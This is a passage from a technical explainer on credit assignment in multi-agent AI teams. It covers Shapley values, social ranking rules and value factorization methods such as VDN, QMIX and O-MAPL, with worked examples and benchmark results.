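Without such a limit on how fast returns diminish, the estimate can fail completely. Suppose 40 agents form two groups of 20. Any member of one group can supply a fact worth 80 points, any member of the other can supply a fact worth 10, and repeating a fact earns nothing. A coin-toss team includes members of both groups in all but about one in half a million draws, so practically every verdict is 90. A program can learn to predict these verdicts almost perfectly by always answering 90, but they don't show which group supplies which fact. The Shapley value is 4 for each agent in the first group and 0.5 for each agent in the second. Balkanski and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that the shares can't always be estimated even when the value function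 can be learned, however much computing power is available. An overseer who could choose the teams would solve this case by judging a few agents working alone.

### Credit from teams that nobody uses

A more basic objection is that the Shapley value depends on teams that nobody would use. If the overseer gave a bare outline 0 instead of 10, the planner's share would fall from 23.3 points to 18.3 and the writer's would rise to 63.3, even though users would read the same reports. Agents that work well in the full team may also behave strangely in a team they were not built for.

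*Compositional RL* interprets the Shapley value as a model's average usefulness over all the teams it might join. This interpretation makes sense for a model that developers will combine with many others, but it is less convincing for an agent with a fixed place in one pipeline. For fixed pipelines, the developer can use retention, which never removes an agent. Ben-Gal and Tong point out that the Shapley value under retention is still a valid training signal because it is an average of valid signals.

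Balkanski and colleagues propose another solution, the data-dependent Shapley value, which uses only the teams that actually occurred. It divides each team's value equally among the members and then averages over the data:

φᵢ = Σ Pr(S) · v(S) / |S|, summed over the teams S that include i,

where Pr(S) is how often team S occurs. This is the only rule that meets a revised set of conditions. The shares must add up to the average score in the data, agents that always appear together must get equal shares, and an agent that never appears must get nothing. When we pool two collections of data, the shares must average in the same proportions as the data. The proof is short. If only one team ever occurs, the first three conditions force an equal division among its members, and any collection of data is a mixture of such cases.

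The data-dependent value can always be estimated, but it mostly credits agents for being present. If the data contain only the full team, the planner, the writer and the checker each get 30 points. If all eight teams occur equally often, the checker gets 22% of the total credit, compared with 9% under the ordinary Shapley value. It receives half of the 10 points that it and the planner score together, although it adds nothing to that score. An overseer wants to give no credit to agents that never affect the outcome, but the revised zero condition guarantees this only for agents that never appear in the data.

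Game theorists have another standard of fairness, the core, which is easier to learn from observed teams. Shares are in the core if they add up to the full team's value and no group of agents receives less than it would have scored by itself. To estimate such shares, one can search for a division of the full team's value that satisfies this condition for every team in the data. For costs, Balkanski and colleagues prove that if the core is not empty, the number of observations needed to make the corresponding condition hold for nearly all further teams of the same kind grows only in proportion to the number of agents. But the core usually permits many divisions. In the example, the planner could receive anything from 10 to 40.

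### Using structure to reduce the cost

The full calculation for ten agents needs values for 1,023 teams. An overseer can estimate the shares with fewer by picking random joining orders and judging the team after each agent joins. A hundred orders take 1,000 verdicts, or about 83 hours at five minutes each. Noise in the verdicts leaves an error of about 2 points in each share, and differences between the orders add to it. Some methods save more evaluations by measuring a different quantity. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), for example, masks one agent at a time, so it measures something closer to leave-one-out.

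Knowing how the agents depend on one another can remove many teams from the calculation. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang et al., 2025) studies seven agents that trade stocks together. Three analyse news, prices and company accounts, three turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and one decides what to trade. Half of the 128 possible teams lack the trader, so they can't make any decision. The method gives teams that can't run a value of 0 without testing them, and reuses intermediate outputs that teams share. It needed over 80% fewer calls to language models than the full calculation. A human overseer would save less, because they would still need to judge each new result even when an analyst's output is reused. The choice to give teams that can't run a value of 0 also affects the shares, as the outline example showed.

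The calculation takes very little computation when a result consists of separate claims and the total score is the sum of their scores. If three agents report the same correct claim, the first to join earns all the points in any joining order, and the other two add nothing. Each is equally likely to join first, so each gets a third. Additivity allows the program to repeat this for every claim and sum the results, so the overseer needs to judge each claim only once. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) applies the same principle to repeated attempts at a problem by one model. The value of a set of attempts depends on how many different lines of reasoning it covers, and attempts that follow the same line share its value equally.

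He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, tested this kind of credit on a task where agents search software documentation for passages that contradict each other. The team's answer contains every distinct contradiction that any member reported. A program values each smaller team by scoring only the claims that team's members made, so the full team has to run only once. This assumes that the agents would have made the same claims in a smaller team, which ignores their influence on one another. The researchers partly corrected for this by passing half of any positive share an agent received to the agents whose messages it had cited.

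They illustrate the shares with a simple score for finding four contradictions. Multiplied by 100, the score gives 25 points for each contradiction found and deducts 6.25 for each false claim.

| Agent | Its claims | Paid for its own claims | Paid the team's score | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two true, one of which agent 2 also found | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 2 | the same true one and one false | 18.75 | 25 | 6.25 |
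| 3 | three false | −18.75 | 25 | −18.75 |

Giving every agent the team's score rewards agent 3 even though it made only false claims. Scoring each agent on its own claims rewards the shared discovery twice. The Shapley shares avoid both problems and add up to the team's 25 points.

For training, He and colleagues used a different score, F1, which combines recall (the percentage of contradictions found) with precision (the percentage of claims that are true). F1 is not a sum over claims, so the shares had to come from the general formula. After 40 training steps, teams of four small models had these results on new documentation:

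| Reward during training | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Each agent's own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| The team's score for everyone | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

Training an agent on its own success more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but made the team worse. Shapley credit mainly taught the agents to make fewer false claims, since even with it they found fewer than one contradiction in ten. In teams of eight, it raised F1 only from 19.5% to 20.1%. The reward also included the citation payments and put a quarter of its weight on the team's score, so it was not pure Shapley credit. In a version of the task where each agent could open only part of the documentation, Shapley shares without the citation payments did about as well as shares with them, which suggests that the shares produced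 most of the benefit.

Dividing a score fairly doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong behaviour. He and colleagues calculate how probable a claim must be for reporting it to raise the expected score. Under recall alone, any probability above zero is enough. When agents trained on their own recall, the number of claims per run rose from about one to 36, and precision fell from 34% to 5%. Under F1, the probability must exceed half of the current F1. If a false claim subtracts c times what a true claim adds, the probability must exceed c / (1 + c). Setting c to 0.5, which makes this threshold one in three, raised precision but also led the agents to withhold correct findings.

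The researchers had planted the contradictions, so a program could check every claim. A human overseer would have to judge each claim separately and record which agent made it. This takes more effort than giving one joint verdict but far less than judging many different teams.

### When the overseer only ranks the teams

A ranking of teams doesn't always determine the order of the agents' Shapley values, and it never determines the values themselves. Some researchers therefore study the social ranking problem, which is to rank individuals using only a ranking of teams, without assuming how much better one team is than another.

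*Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) defines one agent as more desirable than another if putting it in the other's place never makes a team worse and sometimes makes it better. The writer is more desirable than the planner because it does better alone (40 against 10) and with the checker (50 against 10). The planner is more desirable than the checker because it does better alone (10 against 0) and with the writer (70 against 50). The Shapley values will therefore rank the writer first, the planner second and the checker third on any increasing scale.

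Often neither agent is more desirable, because each is the better choice for some teams. Ceteris paribus majority compares two agents by counting how many sets of teammates do better with each one, but these comparisons don't always produce a ranking. The lexicographic excellence rule always does. It counts how many of the best teams include each agent, then breaks ties by the second-best teams, and so on.

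| Place | Teams | Planner | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | AB | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | BC | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | A and AC | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three agents tie when only the best team is considered. The second-best team leaves out the checker, so the checker ranks last. The third-best leaves out the planner, so the planner ranks below the writer. The resulting order is again writer, planner, checker.

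Lexicographic excellence gives absolute priority to the teams at the top of the ranking. Suppose instead that the planner and the writer score 71 together, and the checker scores 70 with either of them. Alone, the checker scores 60 and the other two score 0. The full team still scores 90. Lexicographic excellence puts the checker last because of a one-point difference, while the Shapley value puts the checker 29.5 points ahead of the writer. Some such mistakes are unavoidable when an overseer only ranks teams, because a ranking doesn't distinguish a gap of 1 from a gap of 60. But lexicographic excellence is especially sensitive to small differences near the top.

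Overseers rarely rank every possible team. *Consistencies in Social Ranking* (Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti, 2026) therefore compares rules by how they combine rankings of different teams. Suppose that one list ranks small teams, another ranks large teams, and a rule places the planner at least as high as the checker on both. If we merge the lists while keeping the order within each, the rule should still place the planner at least as high, and strictly higher if it did so on either list. Lexicographic excellence meets this requirement for every such merge. Weaker requirements cover only some merges and help to characterize other rules. The requirement for merges that place one entire list above the other helps to characterize a rule that records only whether an agent appears at each level. The requirement for merges that line up the lists from the top does the same for a rule that counts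 only appearances in the best teams.

Missing teams can still distort the rule's ranking. In one of their examples, only three teams are ranked, each pairing agent w with a different partner, and all three tie. Lexicographic excellence puts w first because w appears in three teams and each of the others in only one. The tie gives no reason to think w is better, and ceteris paribus majority ranks all four agents equally. An overseer who uses lexicographic excellence should therefore make sure that all agents appear in about the same number of ranked teams.

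Fewer judgments are enough if adding an agent never makes a team worse. *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings* (Fritz and Moretti, 2026) shows how to calculate the counts from the smallest teams that reach each level. For example, if the smallest teams to score at least 45 are planner with writer and writer with checker, the full team must reach 45 too. The writer then appears in three teams that reach 45, and the other two agents appear in two each. The amount of calculation can still grow exponentially with the number of agents, and the assumption can fail, for example if a careless checker introduces errors.

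A panel of overseers may produce several rankings of the same teams. Suzuki (2026), in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, looks for a rule that matches lexicographic excellence when there is only one ranking and meets two further requirements. First, if one agent does at least as well as another according to each half of the panel, it should do at least as well according to the whole panel. Second, the same should hold when the teams, rather than the panel, are split into two groups. Suzuki proves that no such rule can meet both requirements in full.

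A rule that meets weaker versions of the Shapley axioms ranks one agent above another only if no overseer's ranking puts it lower and at least one puts it higher. All other pairs tie. In one of Suzuki's examples, the rule places researcher 3 above researcher 2 but ties both with researcher 1, so a tie does not mean that two agents are equally good. A large panel that often disagrees would leave most agents tied.

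## Fitting a monotonic value factorization

Shapley shares divide a result among the agents, but they don't directly identify which action an agent should take next. Monotonic value factorization learns a utility for every action an agent can take, and each agent then chooses the action with the highest utility. The only feedback the method needs is a score for the team's result.

Suppose the planner (A) can write a brief plan or a detailed one, and the writer (B) can draft quickly or carefully. The checker always works in the same way, so we can leave it out. The overseer's average scores are:

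| | Quick draft | Careful draft |
|---|---|---|
| Brief plan | 20 | 40 |
| Detailed plan | 30 | 90 |

### Separate choices that make the best joint choice

The best joint action is a detailed plan with a careful draft. The agents will find it without consulting each other if the planner's highest utility belongs to the detailed plan and the writer's to the careful draft. Researchers call this the Individual-Global-Max condition. Write Q_tot(s, u) for the predicted team value when the agents take the joint action u in situation s, and Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) for agent i's utility for its own part of u. The condition is

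argmax Q_tot(s, u) = (argmax Q₁(s, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(s, uₙ)),

where argmax means the action with the highest value. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that agents who meet it need no communication at run time. It also makes the best joint action easy to find. Three agents with 20 options each have 8,000 joint actions but only 60 utilities.

The condition holds whenever Q_tot is monotonic, meaning that it never falls when one agent's utility rises. Starting from any joint action, we can switch the planner to the action with its highest utility, then do the same for the writer, and neither switch can lower the team value. The result is the joint action that the agents would choose separately, so that action is at least as good as any other. A monotonic factorization is the decomposable model of conjoint measurement, applied to actions. Some tables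 also meet the condition even though no monotonic function of utilities can reproduce them.

### VDN adds the utilities

The simplest monotonic function is a sum. Peter Sunehag and colleagues used it in 2017 in value decomposition networks, or VDN:

Q_tot = Q₁(τ₁, u₁) + … + Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ),

where τᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. A neural network computes each agent's utilities from τᵢ. Training repeats four steps:

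1. The agents do the task, mostly taking their highest-utility actions but sometimes acting at random, and the program stores what they saw, what they did and the team's reward.
2. For a stored step, the program looks up the utility of the action each agent took and adds these utilities to get Q_tot.
3. It calculates a target, y = r + γ · max Q_tot(next step), where r is the team's reward at this step and γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards.
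4. It adjusts the networks to shrink the squared error (y − Q_tot)².

If each agent acts once and the overseer then scores the result, the target is the score. In a longer run, the reward r is zero until the overseer gives a score, and the target for each earlier step is based on the estimated value of the next step.

This procedure does not determine which agent earned a given score. If the two utilities add up to 60 and the overseer gives 90, correcting the error raises both utilities equally, even if only the writer did good work. The agents' credits separate over many runs because reports with detailed plans score higher than reports with brief ones.

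### What the sum learns

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out where this process leads. When every agent sees the whole situation, the best-fitting utilities are

Qᵢ(s, uᵢ) = E[y | s, uᵢ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[y | s] + wᵢ(s).

The first term is the average target when agent i takes action uᵢ and the others behave as they do in the data. The second term subtracts most of the overall average. The wᵢ can be any numbers that sum to zero across the agents.

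If the data contain all four combinations of plan and draft equally often, the overall average is 45. With two agents, the formula subtracts half of that, 22.5. Setting the wᵢ to zero gives these utilities:

| Action | Average score with it | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Brief plan | 30 | 7.5 |
| Detailed plan | 60 | 37.5 |
| Quick draft | 25 | 2.5 |
| Careful draft | 65 | 42.5 |

The detailed plan's 37.5 is the 15 points by which it beats the average score of 45, plus half of that average, which is the agent's equal share. The 15 points measure the agent's action against its usual behaviour, as retention does, averaged over whatever the other agents were doing.

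Wang and colleagues contrast this with COMA, an earlier method that also compares an action with the agent's average. If every joint action earns the same reward, COMA gives each agent a credit of 0, while VDN gives each of the n agents 1/n of the reward. COMA uses credit only to determine which actions to make more likely, so adding the same constant to every action's credit makes no difference. VDN's utilities must include the constant because they have to add up to the team's value.

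The formula assumes that, in the data, agents choose independently of one another in any given situation and every action has some chance of being chosen. A writer who drafts carefully only when the plan happens to be detailed would violate this assumption. The formula also assumes that what each agent observes is enough to identify the situation. Wang and colleagues argue that a simple formula is unlikely to exist without both assumptions.

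The utilities also depend on how the agents behaved while the data were being collected. If the writer drafts carefully in 90% of the runs, detailed plans average 84 and brief ones 38. The gap between them grows from 30 points to 46, although the plans have not changed.

### QMIX bends the sum

With these utilities, VDN predicts scores of 10, 50, 40 and 80 for the four combinations, each off by 10 points. More data would not help, because VDN adds the agents' utilities, which forces the two diagonals of its table to have equal totals. The diagonals of the actual scores total 110 and 70.

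VDN still chooses the right joint action in this case, but it estimates the team's score at 80 when the actual score is 90. If a router could also send the request to a single model whose reports score 85, it would choose that model over the better team.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, replaced the sum with a small neural network, the mixing network, that can bend. Give the brief and detailed plans utilities of 0 and 1, give the quick and careful drafts 0 and 2, and let z be the sum of the two chosen utilities. The function

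Q_tot = 20 + 10z + 40 · max(0, z − 2)

never falls as z rises, and it fits the table exactly:

| Joint action | Overseer's score | VDN's prediction | z | Value after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief plan, quick draft | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Detailed plan, quick draft | 30 | 40 | 1 | 30 |
| Brief plan, careful draft | 40 | 50 | 2 | 40 |
| Detailed plan, careful draft | 90 | 80 | 3 | 90 |

QMIX learns such a function together with the utilities. Each agent's network takes the agent's latest observation and last action, along with a memory of earlier ones, and produces a utility for every available action. The mixing network then combines the utilities of the chosen actions into Q_tot.

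Separate networks, called hypernetworks, set the weights of the mixing network. They receive the full situation, including things no single agent can observe. QMIX takes the absolute value of the weights they produce, so Q_tot cannot fall when a utility rises. The constants, such as the −2 in the formula, can have either sign. Because the situation enters only through the hypernetworks, it can raise or lower the team's value, and the restriction applies only to the utilities.

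The loss is the same squared error as in VDN, but the mixing network scales the error that reaches each agent's utility in proportion to the slope of Q_tot with respect to that utility. If the slope is 2 for the writer and 0.5 for the planner, the same error pushes the writer's utility four times as hard as the planner's. Because no slope is negative, a better score than expected never pushes down the utility of any agent's chosen action. After training, the developer can discard the mixing network and keep only the agents' networks.

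Rashid and colleagues showed the effect in a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables, and then both agents act. In one table, every joint action gives a reward of 7. In the other, the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 8. The agents acted entirely at random during training, so the training data for both methods covered every joint action. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for the joint action with a reward of 8, so it chose the table where every reward is 7. QMIX learned a value of 8.00 for that action and obtained the reward of 8.

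### From StarCraft to later comparisons

The main tests in 2018 were six battles in StarCraft II, with between three and nine units on each side. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. The team earned reward for the damage it did, with bonuses for kills and victory. Agents that learned independently from the team's reward never won consistently. VDN outperformed them in every battle, and QMIX did best overall, though VDN matched it when both sides had eight identical marines. In the two largest battles with mixed units, VDN did worse than a simple rule of attacking the nearest enemy.

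Rashid and colleagues also removed parts of QMIX to see which ones mattered. In battles with mixed units, a mixing network without access to the full game state did about as well as VDN or slightly better, but worse than the complete QMIX. A weighted sum with access to the full state also did worse than QMIX, so QMIX's advantage depended on both the state information and nonlinear mixing.

Later comparisons are less favourable to QMIX. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested eleven methods on cooperative tasks and found QMIX mediocre on most of them. The most consistent were MAPPO and MAA2C, which train each agent's policy with the help of a critic, and QPLEX and CDS, which use a richer factorization. The table gives average scores on some of the tasks, where higher is always better:

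| Task | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | MAA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 2 agents | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Opening doors for one another, 4 agents | −211 | −652 | −136 | −282 |
| Opening doors for one another, 6 agents | −3,462 | −5,184 | −494 | −547 |
| Robot warehouse, 4 agents | 0.0 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 6.9 |
| Cooperative Pong, 2 agents | 199.6 | 197.8 | 13.2 | −0.3 |

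Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that factorization falls behind as the number of agents grows. The pattern is clear, but the foraging task with five agents also used a larger grid, so the number of agents may not be the only cause. They ran QMIX with default settings and did not test VDN.

In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) found the reverse of the original ranking of VDN and QMIX. They used a grid world where an agent can block a laser of its own colour so that others can pass, and trained five methods on five sets of layouts, each requiring a different pattern of help among three agents. On new layouts, VDN came first in all five sets and QMIX last. On average, 16.1% of VDN's agents reached an exit, compared with 6.9% of QMIX's.

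These percentages are a poor measure of cooperation, because most of the agents that escaped did so without their teammates. All three agents escaped in only 332 of 15.75 million test runs. Simpler layouts with two agents and no need for help are a fairer test of basic competence. In those layouts, both agents escaped in 78.8% of runs with MAPPO, 75.7% with VDN and 55.1% with QMIX. QMIX can represent every function that VDN can, so its lower scores must come from the learning. A larger set of possible functions evidently doesn't guarantee that training will find a good one.

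In all of these tests, a program calculated the reward, and the agents usually received it during the run. One human verdict at the end would give them much less to learn from. The agents also chose from short lists of actions, so a developer working with language models would have to apply these methods to broad choices, such as whether to write a short plan or a detailed one.

### What the utilities do not measure

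It is tempting to read an agent's utility as its contribution. Under a general monotonic mixer, this is a mistake, because very different utilities can fit the same team values. In the example, plans worth 0 and 1 and drafts worth 0 and 2 reproduce the four scores. So do plans worth 0 and 100 and drafts worth 0 and 1, if the mixing function is

Q_tot = 20 + 0.1 · Q_A + 20 · Q_B + 40 · max(0, 0.01 · Q_A + Q_B − 1),

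where Q_A is the planner's utility and Q_B the writer's. All the weights are non-negative, so QMIX's restriction allows this function too.

The second set of utilities makes the planner's choice look a hundred times as important as the writer's, but the writer's choice matters more. Switching to a careful draft adds 20 points with a brief plan and 60 with a detailed one, while switching to a detailed plan adds 10 points with a quick draft and 50 with a careful one. Both sets correctly rank the detailed plan above the brief one and the careful draft above the quick one. That order is all the agents need to choose well, and all the team values determine. Because QMIX's weights change with the situation, even a single agent's utility gaps can't be compared across requests.

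VDN's utilities are more informative. The wᵢ in the formula let us add 20 to both of the planner's utilities and subtract 20 from both of the writer's without changing any prediction, so the credit for the best report could be 37.5 for the planner and 42.5 for the writer, or 57.5 and 22.5. Either way, the gap between an agent's two actions is 30 points for the plans and 40 for the drafts.

Garrido-Merchán writes that factorization, like the Shapley value, makes the credits add up to the team's return by construction. This is true of VDN if "return" means the predicted return, but not of QMIX, which can map agent utilities of 1 and 2, or of 100 and 1, to the same predicted team return of 90.

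The Shapley value can be computed from the same table, with a brief plan and a quick draft as the baseline. The detailed plan adds 10 points if the planner improves first and 50 if it improves second, so its share of the 70-point gain is the average, 30. The careful draft's share is 40. These shares equal VDN's gaps, but the match depends on having two agents and balanced data. When the writer drafts carefully in 90% of the runs, VDN's gap for the plans becomes 46, while the Shapley share is still 30.

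With three agents, VDN's gaps differ slightly from the Shapley shares even when the data are balanced. For example, the planner, the writer and the checker might each either take part or sit out, with all eight possible teams appearing equally often. By the formula of Wang and colleagues, VDN's gaps are then the with-minus-without averages for coin-toss teams. Reweighting the same verdicts by team size would turn these gaps into Shapley shares. No reweighting can extract Shapley shares from QMIX's utilities alone, because some of the information needed is in the mixing function.

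### Learning from stored runs

Overseers take a long time to judge runs, so a developer may want to train on a fixed set of runs that people have already judged. This is risky with VDN when a run has several steps. Wang and colleagues constructed a task with two situations and two agents, each with two actions, in which only one joint action earns a reward. When the data come from agents acting at random and γ is above 0.8, VDN's estimates grow without limit from any starting point.

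The cause is a feedback loop. A sum overestimates the value of some joint actions, step 3 of the training picks the highest estimate, and that estimate becomes part of the next target. The loop can't arise if each agent acts once and the target is only the overseer's score.

Fresh data from agents that mostly follow their current best actions reduce the problem, because the sum then fits best on the actions those agents prefer. In the plans and drafts example, VDN's estimate for the best joint action is 80 when the data are balanced, but 89.6 when each agent takes its better action 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove that if the agents act at random rarely enough, at least one stable set of estimates leads to the best policy. With fixed collections of StarCraft runs instead of fresh data, VDN did poorly, and two richer factorizations did much better.

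### Learning from preferences between runs

*O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) fits a factorization to a fixed set of preferences. Each preference labels the better of two trajectories, which are complete records of what the agents saw and did. As usual, the Bradley-Terry model links the preferences to scores. A trajectory's score is the sum of its rewards over all steps.

The common approach has two stages. It first learns a reward function that explains the preferences, then trains the agents on that reward. O-MAPL combines the stages by using the relation between rewards and values. The value of acting now is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation that follows, so the reward must be

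r = Q_tot(s, u) − γ · E[V_tot(s′)],

where V_tot(s′) is the value of the next situation s′. Any guess at the values therefore implies a reward for every step, and the program adjusts Q_tot until the implied rewards explain the preferences.

In O-MAPL, Q_tot is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities plus a constant, and another network sets the non-negative weights. This makes O-MAPL closer to VDN than to QMIX. Bui and colleagues chose a weighted sum because it makes the preference objective concave in the utilities, so in theory optimization can't get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum. They prove that a two-layer mixing network loses this property, and earlier work had found that such networks overfit small datasets.

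The method also adds x − x²/2 to the objective for every implied reward x. Without this term, labels that always favour the same kind of trajectory would make the gap in scores grow without limit, the same problem that comparisons with a blank page raised.

Each agent learns to imitate the actions in the data rather than acting directly on its utilities. The program gives an action more weight the more Q_tot exceeds V_tot at that step. All the agents' actions at a given step get the same weight, so a poor action gets a high weight whenever the team's joint action looks good. As in VDN, separating the credit for different agents takes many examples.

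Bui and colleagues tested the method on 19 StarCraft tasks, with 2,000 pairs of trajectories for each. The four alternatives were imitating every preferred trajectory, learning from the preferences separately for each agent, the two-stage approach, and a version of O-MAPL with a plain sum in place of the weighted one. Averaged over the 19 tasks, the win rates were:

| Method | Labels from a rule | Labels from GPT-4o |
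|---|---|---|
| Imitation of preferred trajectories | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Separate learning for each agent | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Reward first, then policies | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Plain sum of utilities | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

Most of the improvement over separate learning came from summing the utilities, and the learned weights added about 3 points. Results varied so much that the difference on any single task could be chance. For example, with rule-based labels on a task with ten units on each side, O-MAPL won 53.7% of battles and the plain sum won 47.9%, each with a spread of more than 20 points. But O-MAPL beat the plain sum on 16 of the 19 tasks with rule-based labels and on 17 with the language model's labels, so it probably has a small real advantage. It also scored highest on three simulated robots, by a wide margin on one and narrowly on the other two.

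None of the preferences came from people. Bui and colleagues say no dataset of human preferences exists for tasks of this kind. One set of labels came from a rule that took trajectories from datasets of known quality, such as poor, medium and expert, and preferred the one from the better dataset. The other set came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, which was given a description of each trajectory with details such as the units' health and positions.

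An overseer comparing two reports has no such list and makes mistakes that a rule based on known quality doesn't. At five minutes per comparison, labelling 2,000 pairs would take a person about 167 hours per task. These results show that a factorization can learn from joint preferences when the labels are quick to produce and fairly consistent, but they don't show how well it would learn from human labels.

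### Combining factorization with Shapley credit

Some researchers have tried to get utilities that both guide action and measure contribution. A group led by Jianhong Wang proposed Shapley Q-value in 2020 and a successor, SHAQ, in 2022.

Shapley Q-value gives each agent its own critic. Given a sampled order in which agents join the team, the critic estimates how much the agent's action adds to the actions of those before it. Averaging these estimates over several orders approximates the agent's Shapley value, and the agent learns from this average instead of the team's reward. In simulations of navigation, hunting and road traffic, agents trained this way learned faster than those trained with several standard methods.

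SHAQ applies the idea to methods like VDN. It computes the team's value by summing the agents' utilities, but first uses a learned factor to rescale the utility of any agent that doesn't take its highest-utility action. If that factor is fixed at 1, SHAQ becomes VDN.

Neither method runs smaller teams to measure their value. Training checks the critics' estimates only against the full team's reward, which constrains the sum of the agents' shares. How that sum is split depends on the critics' extrapolation. The first example had the same problem, because many different tables of team values fitted a score of 90. The shares can be useful for training and still differ from the Shapley values that verdicts on smaller teams would give.

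The theoretical guarantees depend on convexity, a condition on the team values. Garrido-Merchán defines a game as convex if an agent's marginal contribution never shrinks as the team it joins grows. The game with the planner, the writer and the checker meets this condition.

In a convex game, the Shapley shares always lie in the core, so no group of agents would do better by itself. Shapley Q-value and SHAQ rely on this to argue that agents that each pursue their own share will also reach the best result for the team.

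Agents that duplicate one another break the condition. For the two agents who each score 50 alone and 50 together, the core is empty, because each would need at least 50 from a total of 50. Their Shapley shares are still defined, but the argument that pursuing these shares leads to the best joint result no longer applies.

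## How both methods fail when agents need, duplicate or must match one another

The Shapley value and monotonic value factorization both assign numbers to individual agents. How much these numbers leave out depends on how the agents interact. This is easiest to see in small games where every score is known.

### Three games with the same credit

Suppose two agents score 100 together and 0 if neither takes part. Both might be necessary. Either might be enough alone, for example if each can find the one fact that matters. Or each might add 50 points whatever the other does.

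| Game | One agent alone | Both agents | Shapley value | Leave-one-out contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 100 | 50 and 50 | 100 and 100 |
| Either suffices | 100 | 100 | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Each adds 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |

When both agents are needed, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 100. When either suffices, the first adds 100 and the second adds 0. Averaged over the two joining orders, each agent gets 50 in both games. Any other fair division would also give the same result for both games, because the agents are interchangeable in each, and symmetry and balance then require an equal split.

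If an overseer removed one agent, the score would fall to 0 in the first game, stay at 100 in the second and fall to 50 in the third. A credit of 50 predicts the loss correctly only in the third game, where the agents don't interact. Leave-one-out predicts it correctly in all three games, since it measures the loss from removing one agent, but it is misleading about larger changes. In the second game, where either agent suffices, a developer who saw two contributions of 0 could drop both agents and lose the whole score.

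With two agents, the two measures together do distinguish the games. The leave-one-out contributions add up to 200, 0 and 100, and subtracting the team's 100 points leaves 100, −100 and 0. This difference measures the interaction between the agents, and is positive when they are complementary, negative when they are redundant and zero when they are additive. This doesn't always work with three agents, because they can form seven teams (counting single agents), each with its own value, and the two measures give only six numbers.

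We can apply value factorization to the same games by treating "take part" and "sit out" as each agent's two actions. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, an additive fit gives each agent a 50-point difference between its two actions in every game, which matches the Shapley value. But its predictions are wrong for the first two games. When both agents are needed, it predicts −25 for no agents, 25 for one and 75 for two. When either suffices, it predicts 25, 75 and 125.

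A monotonic model fits all three games exactly. If z is the number of agents taking part, the scores are 100 · max(0, z − 1), 100 · min(1, z) and 50z, none of which falls as z rises. Complementarity and redundancy alone therefore don't prevent a monotonic model from fitting. But each agent's utility is the same in all three games, 0 for sitting out and 1 for taking part, so only the mixing function distinguishes the games. A developer who discards that function after training, as QMIX allows, loses the information about what would happen if an agent left.

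### When two choices must match

Monotonic models can't represent a reversal, where the better choice for one agent depends on what another agent chooses. Suppose two agents write the two halves of a report at the same time, and each aims its half at either experts or beginners. The overseer scores the report 100 if the halves match and 0 if they don't.

| | Second half for experts | Second half for beginners |
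|---|---|---|
| First half for experts | 100 | 0 |
| First half for beginners | 0 | 100 |

If all four combinations are equally common, the average score is 50 for each choice, so an additive fit predicts 50 for every report. Shapley credit doesn't distinguish the choices either. Starting from a report for experts, the first agent to switch to beginners lowers the score by 100 points and the second raises it by 100, so each agent's average credit for switching is 0.

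The best monotonic fit has to treat one audience as the better choice for each agent. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) gives the two solutions for a game of this form. On a scale of 100, one assigns 100 to a report for experts and 33 to each of the other three combinations, which is their average. The other does the same with a report for beginners. Both have the same squared error, so the data can't determine which one training will find.

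Either solution leads the agents to a matching report, so the team scores 100. The error matters if circumstances change. If a client asks for a report for beginners and the developer fixes the first agent's choice accordingly, the model that favours experts predicts 33 whatever the second agent does. The real score is 100 if the second agent matches the first and 0 if it doesn't.

Agents trained with an additive model can also learn to match once they both favour one audience. If each agent writes for experts 60% of the time, writing for experts averages 60 points and writing for beginners 40, so both agents will write for experts more often. At 90%, the averages are 90 and 10. The model then values writing for experts 80 points above writing for beginners, even though neither audience is better. That gap helps an agent match its partner, but it reflects the partner's habit more than the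 merit of the choice.

### When half of the best pair looks like a bad choice

Matching becomes harder to learn when a mismatch brings a lower reward than a safe choice. *QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game, often reused in later papers, in which two agents each choose A, B or C without seeing the other's choice.

| | Second agent: A | Second agent: B | Second agent: C |
|---|---|---|---|
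| First agent: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| First agent: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| First agent: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

We can think of A as an ambitious approach that works only if both agents adopt it, and of B and C as safe approaches. The scores count points above or below an ordinary report.

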